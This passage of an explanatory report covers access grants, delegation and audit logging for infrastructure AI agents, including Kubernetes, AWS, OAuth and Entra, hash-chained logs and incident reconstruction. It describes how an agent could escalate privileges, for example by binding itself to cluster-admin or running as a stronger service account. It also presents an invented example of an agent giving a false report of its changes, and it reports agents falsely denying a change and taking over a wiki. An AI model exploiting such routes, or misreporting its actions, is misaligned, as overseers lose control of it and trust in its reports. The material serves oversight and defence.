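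Agents that each stay within their own limits can still remove too much capacity together, as when two agents each drain a cell. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record of the remaining allowance, in which an agent checks and reserves its part in one indivisible step. If a service has twelve copies and can spare two, and one agent reserves both removals, the other agent cannot reserve any.

Companies can also overlook credentials that belong to no person. Railway lets administrators sort staff into groups that can each see only certain projects, but its *Access groups* warns that a workspace token reaches every project because it has no group membership to check. Railway advises treating such a token as equivalent to administrator access.

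### When an agent can edit roles

In Kubernetes, a role is a list of permissions, and a role binding attaches the role to a principal. Suppose the agent from the 02:14 example may edit roles and bindings but may not read secrets, the objects where a cluster stores passwords and keys. If Kubernetes checked nothing else, the agent could use a single request either to add "read secrets" to a role it already holds or to bind itself to cluster-admin, a built-in role that allows everything.

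Kubernetes prevents a principal from granting permissions it doesn't have. A principal can create or edit a role only if it already holds every permission in that role, over at least the same part of the cluster, and the same condition applies to binding a role to somebody. An agent under these rules can copy its own access to others but can't increase it. The rules apply even in clusters that use a different authorisation system.

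Two special permissions lift the restrictions. "Escalate" lets its holder write any permission into a role, and "bind" lets its holder assign roles that it doesn't have. The Kubernetes documentation shows how "bind" can let a user grant others the admin, edit and view roles within one namespace, a named division of a cluster. The sample rules limit which roles the user can grant but not who can receive them, so the user could make itself an admin. An agent that a company had set up in the same way to handle access requests could do the same.

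An agent may be able to gain more access without editing any roles. Kubernetes' built-in edit role can't be used to view or change roles, but it does allow running programs as any service account (an identity for software) in the namespace. According to Kubernetes' documentation, an agent with that role could therefore run a program under a more powerful account and act through it. Since no role changes, a review of recent access grants would miss this.

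The Amazon Web Services (AWS) document *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* (IAM is identity and access management) describes a policy that sets the maximum permissions a user can have but grants none. A user can do only what both its ordinary policy and its boundary allow. In the document's example, an administrator named María lets Zhang create user accounts only if he attaches a particular boundary to each one. He cannot edit that boundary or remove it from any user, including himself. When he forgets to attach it, AWS refuses to create the account.

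If an agent took Zhang's place, the same rules would stop it from creating an unrestricted account. But AWS's limit applies to the new account, which can still have more access than its creator. In the example, Zhang can't open the company's file storage, but he can create a user who can. AWS says María is in effect trusting him with the storage. He can also create access keys for other users, so an agent in his position could create an account, take its keys and read the files itself. The boundary for accounts that an agent creates should therefore be no wider than the access the company would give the agent directly.

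Boundaries also have an exception for permissions attached to a resource. If the policy on a stored password names a user in the same account, that user can read the password even though the boundary doesn't include the password service. Only an explicit denial in the boundary would prevent this.

Both mechanisms limit how much access can be granted, but neither checks whether anyone needs it. If the agent from the 02:14 example could already edit everything in the cluster, Kubernetes would let it give another agent the same power even if the other agent didn't need it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent make a permitted choice from authority to expand what it may do. An agent can look up Alice's address in a company directory, but an instruction in a document to copy in Bob can't authorise it to do so. By the same reasoning, a support ticket for administrator rights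 is only a request, and the agent should pass it to a person who can approve it.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes treating each delegation between agents as a contract with conditions, such as an expiry time or a requirement that the agent be on the company's network. The system checks the conditions whenever the agent acts. Each delegation in a chain must also be narrower than the one before, which is stricter than Kubernetes, where a principal can pass on all of its permissions.

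### Cloudflare's permission change

Access changes can cause failures even when nobody misuses the access. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many other companies, had its worst outage since 2019 on 18 November 2025 after its staff, not an AI agent, changed permissions in a database. They were trying to make the database's access controls more precise (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

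Users of the database already had implicit access to a set of underlying tables. At 11:05 UTC, staff began making that access explicit, which also let users see the tables' descriptions. Every five minutes, an automated query used table descriptions to build a file for Cloudflare's bot detection. The query didn't specify which database the descriptions should come from, so it began to return duplicates, and the file more than doubled in length. The software that read the file on Cloudflare's servers normally received about 60 entries and could accept at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed.

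The fault was harder to recognise because staff were introducing the change gradually, which is normally a sensible precaution. The query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it ran on, so the network failed, recovered and failed again, and the team at first suspected an attack. Prince gives the start of the outage as 11:20 in his text and 11:28 in his timeline. Engineers stopped producing new files and distributed an earlier one, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. All systems were working normally at 17:06.

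A company that treats access grants as paperwork would have had no reason to expect these errors. The new permission gave users almost nothing they couldn't already reach, so a security review might well have passed it. Testing the programs that read from the database, as a company would before changing the database software, could have caught the problem. Seeing recent access changes alongside recent software releases would also have helped the team investigating the errors, since the permission had been granted less than half an hour before the errors began.

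### Expiry and revocation

Access that expires is safer than access that somebody has to remember to remove. Crane's token still worked when the agent found it in a forgotten file. Bengio and colleagues recommend time-limited credentials that the agent can't transfer. According to AWS, a principal can take on a role for a session and receive temporary credentials, which last one hour by default and 12 hours at most. AWS also lets customers give outside suppliers temporary access. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* describes sessions that end after an approved period unless the customer ends them sooner.

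Expiry helps most with credentials that nobody is using any more. It does little against an agent that makes a mistake during its session, because a credential that lasts an hour is still valid throughout a mistake that takes nine seconds.

How quickly revocation ends access depends on the credential. An API token stops working as soon as a Railway customer deletes it. If the customer instead revokes access for an application that logged in through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user, the application can't renew its access but can keep using its existing tokens for up to an hour.

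On AWS, temporary credentials stay valid until they expire, but their permissions can change. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that the system evaluates permissions at every request, so removing them from a role also affects existing sessions, though the change sometimes takes a few minutes to apply. Permissions attached to a resource may remain in effect and have to be denied separately.

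AWS also has a button that revokes a role's active sessions. It adds a rule that denies everything to any session that began before that moment or in roughly the next 30 seconds, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. The rule cuts off everyone using the role, including people and other agents that did nothing wrong. It doesn't affect later sessions, so the company also has to remove the agent's permission to take on the role. Otherwise, the agent can start a new session a minute later and continue.

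### What revocation leaves in place

Revoking a principal's access does not reverse what the principal did with it. Suppose the company withdraws all of the agent's permissions at 02:15, one minute after the request. The desired state still specifies eight copies of version 42, and the Deployment controller, which has its own permissions, continues to enforce it. If the agent had also bound a role to another agent, that binding would remain, because Kubernetes doesn't delete bindings when their creator loses access.

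Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of revoking an agent's access depends on how far an operation has progressed. Revocation can block future reads of a database, but it can't recall information the agent has already sent or cancel a request that another service has accepted. If a request timed out, revocation prevents the agent from trying again, but somebody still has to ask the service whether the first attempt succeeded. Other agents that received part of the task may also still be working. VERA, a proposed system that Zhou and Zhang describe, records delegations as a network, so withdrawing one link also removes access that depended on it, unless the recipient has another valid source of authority.

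After revoking an agent's access, the company needs a list of everything the agent did under the grant, including any access it gave to others. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording which version of a grant authorised each operation, which would let the company produce that list.

### The access-grant record

Each grant must be recorded before operations can refer to its record. The table shows records for two invented grants in the running example. One is the standing access of the agent that resizes the service at night. The other is access that this agent requests for a diagnostic agent, which checks whether traffic has really fallen.

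| Field | Standing access for the scaling agent | Temporary access for the diagnostic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Grant and version | G-101, version 3 | G-102, version 1 |
| Recipient | The scaling agent's own service account | The diagnostic agent's own service account |
| Requested by | An engineer on the platform team | The scaling agent, at 02:14 |
| Approved by | Head of the platform team, under the access policy | On-call engineer at 02:20, under the rule for temporary read access |
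| Accountable person | The scaling agent's sponsor | The diagnostic agent's sponsor |
| Reason | Reduce idle capacity overnight | Check a traffic reading before a capacity cut |
| Access before the grant | Read the service's traffic data | None |
| Access requested | Change the number of copies of one service | Edit everything in the cluster |
| Access granted | As requested | Read the traffic data and logs of one service |
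| Further conditions | Midnight to 05:00, at least ten copies, enforced by an admission check | None |
| May the recipient pass it on? | No | No |
| Start and end | 1 December to 1 March, then a new approval | 02:20 to 04:20 the same night |
| Credential | One-hour token, issued for each run and not saved to a file | One-hour token, renewable until 04:20 |
| How to revoke it | Delete the role binding and stop issuing tokens | Delete the role binding and stop issuing tokens |
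| Revoked or expired | Still active | Binding deleted at 04:20 |
| Changes made under it | Link to the matching audit log entries | None, read-only |

Some of these fields have to come from the system. If Crane had kept a record like this, he would have entered "add and remove domains" as the reason for his token and, believing that was all it could do, entered the same under "access granted". The record would have shown the error only if software had filled in that field by querying Railway for what the token could access. The end date also depends on the system, because a Kubernetes role binding has no expiry setting and something has to delete it at 04:20.

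A provider's log can supply part of the record. Railway logs the creation, editing and deletion of access groups, along with changes to their members and projects, and lets workspace administrators see the entries. Its list of logged events doesn't include a reason or an end date, so the customer would have to keep those elsewhere and link them to the log.

The record is also useful when grant G-101 comes up for renewal on 1 March. The reviewer can compare the permissions with the changes the agent made. If the agent never resized the service in the three months, the reviewer can let the grant lapse. If the log contains refused requests to change the image, the reviewer should find out why the agent kept trying before approving another three months.

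## Do the logs show which agent acted, and for whom?

Each agent in the running example had its own account under the access-grant record. Many agents instead use a key shared by several programs, or the login of the engineer who started them. The audit log can then describe a change accurately without showing that an agent made it.

### The 02:14 request under three arrangements

Suppose an engineer called Dana gave the agent its task before going home. The simplified entries below show what the log might contain, depending on how the company has set up the agent's access.

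```
Shared credential
02:14:07  user=ops-automation                update chat  copies=8 image=42  allowed

Dana's own login
02:14:07  user=dana                          update chat  copies=8 image=42  allowed

Delegation
02:14:07  user=dana  actor=scaling-agent-7   update chat  copies=8 image=42  allowed
```

| Can an investigator tell from the entry... | Shared credential | Dana's own login | Delegation |
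|---|---|---|---|
| what the request asked for, and whether the cluster accepted it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| whether a person or an agent sent it? | No | No, and it points to Dana | Yes |
| which agent sent it? | No | No | Yes |
| whose authority the sender used? | Only the shared account's | Dana's | Dana's |
| whether Dana knew about this change? | No | No | No |
| why the sender chose eight copies? | No | No | No |

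When a person and an agent share a credential, investigators have to rely on circumstantial evidence to tell which of them acted. CloudTrail, the audit log for Amazon's cloud, records the username, key, network address and client software. In a sample entry from AWS, a user named Mary_Major runs a command with version 2.13.5 of the AWS command-line tool on a Linux machine. If an agent on the same machine ran the same command with her key, those fields would all match. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static API keys an antipattern for agents, partly because they convey no identity and work for anyone who holds them, as the PocketOS token did.

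The entry under Dana's own login is more misleading because it wrongly identifies her as the person who made the change. Since the change was made at 02:14, she can at least say she was asleep. If the agent had made it at 14:14, while she was at her desk, she might have no way to show that she didn't make it herself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes agents acting under a user's login as a common arrangement and recommends replacing it with delegation, in which the agent remains distinguishable from the user.

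Delegation identifies both the agent and the person it acts for, but an agent on a schedule may not be acting for anyone. The scaling agent's standing access, grant G-101, belongs to its own service account, so the log would list only scaling-agent-7. That entry is accurate, and an investigator who needs a person can look up the grant to find the agent's sponsor. Adding Dana's name just to include a human would make the log less accurate if she had nothing to do with that night's run.

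The opposite problem arises when an agent works for a whole team. If Dana and a colleague both give it instructions in a chat channel, its credential can usually name only one of them. South found no widely used protocol for agents that several people share. The company could name whoever asked for each change, provided the agent can tell which instruction led to it.

### Token exchange and the "act" claim

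An extension to the OAuth standard can produce the delegation entry. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) distinguishes two ways for one principal to use another's rights. Under impersonation, the agent receives Dana's rights, and a service that accepts the token can't distinguish the agent from her. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it represents Dana.

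1. Dana signs in, and the company's authorisation server issues a token that identifies her.
2. The agent obtains a token that identifies itself.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the server, Dana's as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token". It also specifies the service it wants to use and the permissions it needs.
4. The server validates both tokens and checks whether the agent may act for Dana. Her token can include a "may_act" claim that identifies a party with that right. (A claim is a single statement inside a token.)
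5. The server issues a new token that identifies both of them, and the agent presents it to the cluster.

The new token might contain the following claims. The notes after the slashes are explanations and wouldn't appear in a real one.

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",               // the server that issued the token
  "aud": "chat-cluster",                // the service it is for
  "exp": 1796179440,                    // expires at 02:44 UTC, 2 December 2026
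  "scope": "scale-chat",                // what the holder may do
  "sub": "dana",                        // whose authority the agent is using
  "act": { "sub": "scaling-agent-7" }   // the agent that is using it
}
```

The agent gets this result only if it sends both tokens. Jones explains that if it sends only Dana's, delegation is impossible and the new token identifies only her. Even when the agent sends both, the server's policy determines whether the new token includes both identities. A company can therefore use token exchange throughout its systems and still have logs that don't distinguish Dana's actions from her agent's.

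Suppose the scaling agent now asks a diagnostic agent to check the traffic reading, and that this time the diagnostic agent works under Dana's authority instead of a grant of its own. It exchanges the token it received for another, in which one "act" claim sits inside the other:

```
"sub": "dana",
"act": {
  "sub": "diagnostic-agent-3",
  "act": { "sub": "scaling-agent-7" }
}
```

The outer "act" claim identifies the agent using the token now. The inner one identifies the agent before it, and a longer chain would continue inwards to the first agent that Dana authorised. The inner names are there for people who read the log later, and Jones requires services to ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. If the company became suspicious of the scaling agent at 02:16, the cluster couldn't refuse the diagnostic agent's request on the grounds that the scaling agent had started it.

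Those readers should treat the inner names with some caution. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposed addition to the standard, treats them only as preserved context, because the server that issues the latest token hasn't independently authenticated the earlier agents. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the existing standard also has no common rules for preserving and validating the chain over several exchanges. One company's server might keep the whole chain and another's only the latest agent, so a short chain doesn't prove that few agents took part.

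The two proposals also identify the agent in different fields. Kasselman and colleagues use "client_id", which identifies the program registered with the authorisation server. McGuinness objects that one registration can cover several agents. If a vendor registers its coding assistant once and forty engineers at a company run copies of it, every copy might have the same client_id. A log based on that field would show which product made the change but not which copy. McGuinness's proposal instead identifies the running agent in the "act" claim, together with the naming system its identifier comes from, since two companies could each have a "scaling-agent-7".

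### What AWS records

A company can get much of the same information on AWS without OAuth. When a program takes on an AWS role, it supplies a session name, which CloudTrail records in the session's log entries. The program can also set a source identity, usually a person's username. It can't change the source identity afterwards, and the value stays attached if the session takes on another role. Dana's agent could use "scaling-agent-7-run-0412" as its session name and "dana" as its source identity. Because the program chooses both values, the company also needs a policy that restricts what each agent may enter.

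AWS has added more specific markers for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. AWS runs several MCP servers for its customers and says that agents can call more than 15,000 AWS operations through one of them. The servers attach two keys to every request they pass on. The key aws:ViaAWSMCPService is "true" if the request came through any of the servers, and aws:CalledViaAWSMCP contains the server's name. A company can use these keys in its access policies, for example to let Dana delete files herself but block her agent from deleting them through MCP.

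CloudTrail records the server's name in a field called "invokedBy". A sample entry from AWS shows a developer's role and session, with "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com" as the invoker. This is close to the delegation entry for 02:14, but it identifies the route the request took, not the agent that made it. If Dana ran two different coding agents with the same credentials, requests from both would have the same invokedBy value.

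CloudTrail keeps a separate entry for each tool call, which helps to tell agents apart. An example entry in AWS's documentation contains an MCP session number, the exact parameters the agent sent, and the result. For agents that log in through OAuth, AWS also records which client a user authorised, and later requests include a reference to that sign-in, so an investigator could trace a change back to the sign-in and then to the client. The investigator would have to allow for entries that arrive in no specific order and for tool names that can differ slightly from those the agent's user sees.

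AWS classifies requests passed on by its MCP servers as data events, which CloudTrail records only if the customer has already turned on logging for them. Without that setting, a company could have a policy based on the markers but no record of the requests the policy allowed.

Companies that run their own MCP servers don't get these markers automatically and have to program the server to add tags, such as "AccessType: AI", when it takes on a role. The tags then appear in the log entry for that step, and AWS suggests using the session name to connect that entry to later requests. But AWS's sample code uses the same name, "mcp-server-session", for every run. A company that copied the sample unchanged could tell that its MCP server had sent a request, but would need another field to identify the run. The tags are also only as reliable as the server's code, whereas callers can't forge the keys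 that AWS adds on its own servers.

### What Kubernetes records

The 02:14 request changed a Kubernetes Deployment, so the main record is the cluster's own audit log, even if the cluster runs on AWS. Kubernetes records audit events only if administrators supply a policy, which sets how much detail to keep. At the "Metadata" level, an event shows who updated the Deployment, when, from which address and with what result, but not the contents of the request. An investigator can see the eight copies and the new image only if the policy set the "Request" level or above.

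A Kubernetes event has one field for the user who authenticated and another for an impersonated user. The agent logs in as scaling-agent-7 and adds a header asking to act as Dana. The API server checks that the agent may impersonate her, authorises the request as if she had sent it, and records both names. Kubernetes impersonation therefore has the same effect on the log as delegation, unlike the impersonation Jones describes.

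Impersonation is less useful for limiting access. While the agent impersonates Dana, it can do whatever her account can do in the cluster, which may be far more than resizing one service. The company could have the agent impersonate an account with fewer permissions instead, but would then need a record linking that account to Dana.

Even if an OAuth token names the agent in an "act" claim, a cluster that takes only the username from the token would log "dana" and omit the agent's name. Administrators can configure Kubernetes to copy other claims into extra user fields, which also appear in audit events. They have to do this before the agent makes the change, because the name can't be recovered from the log if the cluster never recorded it.

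### What Microsoft Entra records

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, treats agents as a distinct kind of identity. With its Agent ID feature, a company creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint. An agent can also have its own user account. Microsoft adds a property called agentType to entries in the audit log. Its value is "notAgentic" for ordinary people and programs, and each kind of agent identity has a different value. A separate property identifies the blueprint. If ten agents share a faulty blueprint, an investigator can find the one that made a change and then check the other nine for the same fault.

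Older reports may miss these distinctions because Entra still logs each event under an existing type. Creating an agent identity appears as "Add service principal", and creating an agent's user account appears as "Add user", so a report that counts new users without checking agentType would count agents' accounts as staff. Programs that fetch the log through Microsoft's API also need to send a particular header to receive two of the agentType values, including the one for agents' user accounts.

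Entra records sign-ins in a separate set of logs. An agent may sign in with its own permissions or with those a user delegated, so its sign-ins can be spread over all four sign-in logs, but the "Is Agent" filter brings them together. These records show that an agent obtained access or altered an identity. They wouldn't show the cut from twelve copies to eight. To trace that, the investigator would still need the cluster's log and some way to match the agent's name in the two systems.

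### Calls without a marker, and names lost on the way

A platform can mark only the calls that pass through its own route. Coding agents often have a general-purpose command line as well as MCP tools. If Dana's agent uses the command line to run an ordinary AWS command, the request goes straight to AWS with her credentials, and AWS doesn't add either of the MCP keys. AWS acknowledges this gap and recommends limiting the underlying role's permissions and, where possible, removing general-purpose tools from agents that don't need them.

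A marker is good evidence that a request came through an MCP server, but a missing marker doesn't reliably show that a person made the change. Suppose a company's agents made 1,000 changes last month, 700 through a marked route and 300 through the command line, while its engineers made another 500. A report that counted every unmarked change as an engineer's would attribute 800 changes to the engineers. If the agents' 300 unmarked changes caused incidents at a higher rate than the engineers' own changes, the report would also make the engineers look less reliable than they were.

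Logs can also lose the identity of whoever requested a change when one service calls another. The Deployment controller, for example, makes requests under its own name, so an investigator who starts from the entry for a deleted copy of the service has to work back to the edit that the controller was carrying out. MCP servers in general have a similar problem. South notes that an MCP server has to authenticate separately to the system behind it, often through custom code. If it uses one account for all its users, that system's log will show only the server's account.

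Transaction tokens are a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. They are meant to carry the original caller's identity from one service to the next. A service exchanges the access token it receives for a short-lived token tied to one transaction, and the services behind it pass that token along. The token contains a unique number and details of the original caller, so an investigator could search every log for the same number. This works only if each service passes on the token and records the number, so one older program in the middle could break the trail.

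Kasselman and colleagues list the minimum contents of an audit event as the agent's identifier, the user or system it acted for, the resource, the action, the decision, the time and a number linking the event to the agent's other calls. They would add any risk assessment that influenced the decision and any later revocation, and they require tamper-evident storage. The delegation entry for 02:14 contains most of these items but lacks the linking number.

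### A separate identity for each running agent

Kasselman and colleagues want every agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as that identity exists. This helps most when several copies of an agent run at once. If five copies share an account and one of them shuts down the wrong service, nobody can tell from the log which copy did it. The company may also have to withdraw access from all five to stop one, and it can't give narrower permissions to the copy that needs the least access.

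But somebody has to approve each identity's access, assign it a sponsor, and make sure it is removed when the agent is. A company with 20 agents that each start ten helpers a night would create 6,000 helper identities in a 30-day month. Nobody could review that many by hand, so software would have to issue and retire them. Very short-lived identities also make long-term patterns harder to see. An agent that makes a small mistake every week would appear in the log under a different identity each time, so the mistakes would look unrelated unless the entries also recorded what the runs have in common.

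More precise identities can also make the log larger. AWS recommends that agents get temporary credentials limited to the task each time they use a tool. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls in a night and each leads to one AWS request, taking on a role to get credentials for every call adds another 1,000 entries. This costs little for an agent that makes a few changes, but a company with thousands of busy agents would pay to store and search many entries that only show agents getting credentials.

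For most infrastructure agents, a reasonable compromise is to give each deployed agent a lasting identity and each run a new number. The access grant and the sponsor are attached to the lasting identity, so people have a manageable number of identities to review. The run number goes into the session name or the token, where it can distinguish the 02:14 run from the previous night's. Separate identities for each run make more sense for agents that can grant access or delete data, because the company may need to cut off one run immediately without stopping the others. Entra's separation of blueprints from agent identities suits either approach.

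### Standards at the IETF and NIST

Jones's token exchange has been an internet standard since 2020, but most of the newer work for agents is still in draft. At a meeting of the IETF's OAuth working group on 1 June 2026, George Fletcher said he had asked Claude to find the group's recent drafts on agents and delegation. Claude found 32 from the previous six months, seven of them about how delegation should work. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record his view that "sub" and "act" alone are not enough to represent agents and that audit is a gap. Another participant complained that people were proposing solutions without agreeing on the problem.

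The group has since revised its charter to cover agents that work for users, including those that cross between organisations, according to the IETF's *WG Review Announcement* (2026). The charter set December 2026 as the target for submitting transaction tokens to the IETF's steering group for approval. The group's approval would come later, as would adoption by cloud providers.

Another IETF group, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who include employees of AWS, OpenAI and Okta. A working-group version had replaced it by September. At a June meeting before the adoption, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards", according to minutes from the IETF (2026). He wanted it to explain how WIMSE's identities and OAuth's permissions would fit together. This is also a practical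 problem for logs, because a company needs to know that the agent in one system is the same agent in the other.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) presented a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April, with questions on auditing and on non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party can't later deny an action. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description, reports over 600 formal responses and describes a demonstration project as still planned. NIST has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

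A company can test its own logs without waiting for these standards. It can have Dana and her agent each make the same harmless change in a test cluster, once through every route the agent can use, including the command line. A colleague who wasn't there can then try to work out from the logs alone who made each change and on whose authority. If the colleague can't tell Dana's entry from the agent's for a given route, the company should close that route or log it differently before the agent uses it in production.

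## Can investigators reconstruct what the agent did?

A log entry that names both Dana and scaling-agent-7 shows who sent the 02:14 request and on whose authority. It leaves out what the agent had read, why it chose eight copies, and what state the service ended up in. To learn the rest, investigators have to combine records from several programs and decide how far to trust each one.

### Four sources of evidence

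The agent trace is the only source that shows what information the agent had when it acted, such as a traffic figure it read or the instructions in its prompt. The trace usually comes from the agent's harness, the software that runs the language model, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call in the trace is good evidence that the agent attempted an action, but weak evidence that the cluster carried it out.

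A tool log is a tool's record of the calls it received and the responses it returned. If the tool runs as a separate service, investigators can use its log to confirm that a call arrived with particular parameters. If the tool is part of the harness, the same program writes both the tool log and the harness's own record of the call, so agreement between them adds little evidence.

If the audit policy kept the contents of the request, the control plane's audit log is the best evidence that a change took place, but it does not record the agent's reasons.

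The resulting state is what investigators find in the system afterwards, which in this example is eight copies running image 42. It is hard to dispute while it lasts, but repairing the service overwrites it, so somebody should record it before the repair. The state also rarely shows who created it.

OpenAI ran into this limit after a configuration error that involved no AI agent. OpenAI (2026) reports that in November 2025 it split a large service into smaller ones and set an environment variable incorrectly in one of them. Its API platform then dropped audit events for 18 types of action, including creating API keys, service accounts and users. OpenAI discovered the gap in February 2026, after a customer reported it. Engineers rebuilt part of the log from data the company still had, but they couldn't recover the "actor" field, which identifies who made each change. For some types of event,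 they could reconstruct only the latest update.

Some systems also keep their earlier states, which helps investigators without access to the agent's trace. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts linked to OpenAI's agents on a little-used German wiki and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki was a public website, not cloud infrastructure, but the same method works on any system that keeps old versions. It recovers what the agents wrote but not the instructions they were following.

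### A timeline for the 02:14 change

Suppose customers complain the next morning that the chat service's answers have got worse. To investigate, a colleague of Dana's combines the four sources into one timeline.

| Time | Source | Entry | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:12:31 | Agent trace | Task: reduce idle capacity on chat | Run 0412 |
| 02:12:40 | Tool log | Traffic query for chat, result 31 percent of capacity | Run 0412, call 1 |
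| 02:13:55 | Agent trace | "Eight copies are enough for this traffic" | Run 0412 |
| 02:14:06 | Tool log | Apply the file chat.yaml, copies 12 to 8 | Run 0412, call 2, audit ID 7f3a |
| 02:14:07 | Audit log | Dana, through scaling-agent-7, updates chat to 8 copies and image 42, allowed | Audit ID 7f3a, generation 58 |
| 02:16:20 | Agent trace | "Reduced chat to 8 copies, no other changes" | Run 0412 |
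| 09:05:00 | Resulting state | Eight copies running image 42 | Generation 58 |

Investigators can use identifiers to match records from different sources. The run number links the trace to the tool log. The cluster gives each request an audit ID and returns it with the reply, so if the tool saves the ID, investigators can match its log to the cluster's. Kubernetes increases a Deployment's generation number whenever its desired state changes, which links the audit entry to what the colleague found at 09:05. Matching records by time alone would be less reliable because the agent's machine and the cluster have separate clocks. If the clocks were two seconds apart, the request could appear to arrive before the agent sent it.

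The trace and the tool log show only a cut from twelve copies to eight, while the audit log also shows a change of image. In this example the harness wrote both the trace and the tool log, so they don't count as two independent records. The cluster wrote the audit log independently, and the copies still running in the morning match it, so the colleague can safely conclude that the image changed.

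An admission module could still have changed the image to 42 after the request arrived. At its most detailed setting, the Kubernetes audit log contains both the object the agent sent and the object the cluster returned. Image 42 appears in both, so it came from the agent's side. The colleague opens chat.yaml and finds that an engineer had edited the image line at 18:30 the previous evening. The agent's tool applied the whole file but logged only the number of copies, the one setting the agent had asked it to change.

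The agent's closing report was therefore false, although nothing in its tool's output revealed the mistake. An investigator who read only the trace would have ruled out the new image, which is the most likely cause of the complaints.

### Why the agent's explanation is only testimony

The colleague could also ask the agent why it made the change. A language model answers by generating text that fits the question and any records in its context, not by looking up a stored account of the computation behind its earlier choice. The answer may still be right, but investigators have to check it as they would a witness's statement, and they have to check the PocketOS agent's "confession" the same way. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied making a change, according to TechCentral.ie.

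Reasoning that the agent wrote before acting deserves more weight than an answer it gives later, because the agent couldn't have fitted it to the outcome. It still may not describe what determined the choice. In the trace, the agent gives 31 percent traffic as its reason for choosing eight copies, and the colleague can check that figure against the tool log. Traffic at 31 percent of twelve copies' capacity would use about 47 percent of eight copies' capacity, so eight were enough. But it would use only 62 percent of six copies' capacity, so the same reason could have justified six and doesn't explain why the agent chose eight.

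### Tying a finding to a record

Agents often refer to their evidence by a short label, such as "in-3" for the third input. The label helps an investigator only if the saved trace also includes a table linking it to a particular record. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that table is missing.

The experiment used 64 cases from saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. In each case the agent had called a tool, for example to transfer money, and the harness had prompted it to list the inputs it was relying on. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, acted as investigators. They had to work out which earlier records contained a value in the call, such as the account number, and which of those records the agent had cited. In 28 cases nobody could tell without the table which records the agent had cited, so the correct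 response was that the evidence was insufficient.

Sonnet named a source in 26 of those 28 cases anyway, and 22 of its answers were right. An investigator couldn't have relied on any of them, because nothing in the evidence Sonnet received distinguished the correct guesses from the four wrong ones. A test that scored only accuracy would still have rated Sonnet highly. Luna made 21 unsupported claims, of which 12 were right.

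When the researchers added the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases, and Luna in 21. Over all 64 cases, though, Sonnet's answers matched the full record in only 49 cases, up from 46, so the table mostly made it possible to check answers that had previously been lucky guesses.

Agreement between two models is a poor substitute for the table. In 11 cases without the table, both models gave the same correct answer with no evidence to support it. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels did better than either model, making no errors in the 64 cases. Without the table, it reported insufficient evidence only in the 28 cases that needed the table. Companies could use a similar program to check the citations in an AI-written incident report.

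Yun and colleagues removed the tables themselves, so we can't tell from their results how often companies' logs lack them. The cases also came from only 13 tasks in one simulated bank. But in the running example, if the trace contains "in-3 shows low traffic" and the table is gone, an investigator might assume that in-3 was the reading for chat when the agent had read the figures for another service.

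### Hash chains

Investigators also need to know whether anyone has altered the records since the harness or the cluster wrote them. Tamper-evident logging makes such alterations detectable, usually with a hash function. This is a calculation that turns any text into a short value, such that changing one character changes the value and nobody can practically find a second text that produces the same one. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, write this as

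eᵢ.prev = H(eᵢ₋₁)

where eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function, and "prev" is the field that holds the previous entry's hash. A chain of three entries from the agent's run might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
1   prev=0000   02:12:40   read traffic for chat: 31 percent
2   prev=9c41   02:14:06   apply chat.yaml: copies 12 to 8
3   prev=5e07   02:16:20   report to Dana: done
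```

The value 9c41 is the hash of entry 1, and 5e07 is the hash of entry 2, including its "prev" field. If someone later edits entry 2 to read "copies 12 to 10", its hash changes to, say, b83d. Entry 3 still contains 5e07, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with another entry also breaks the chain.

When Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, a plain chain revealed the edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed those at the final entry, which has no later entry to expose a change. It also failed to detect any forks, in which an operator shows two people different continuations of the same log, because each version is internally consistent.

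Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for agents on personal computers and acknowledges that someone with full administrator access could do this. An agent that manages infrastructure might have that access to the machine that stores its log. The company should therefore send the log to an account that the agent can't reach, or at least keep a copy of the latest hash there.

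Agent Flight Recorder does this by grouping events into batches, for example of 100, and publishing one hash per batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Each published value also depends on the one before it:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ∥ Rₜ₋₁)

Here Mₜ is a hash that covers all the events in batch t, Rₜ is the published value, and ∥ joins its two inputs. Using the batches and published values, the researchers detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork in their tests.

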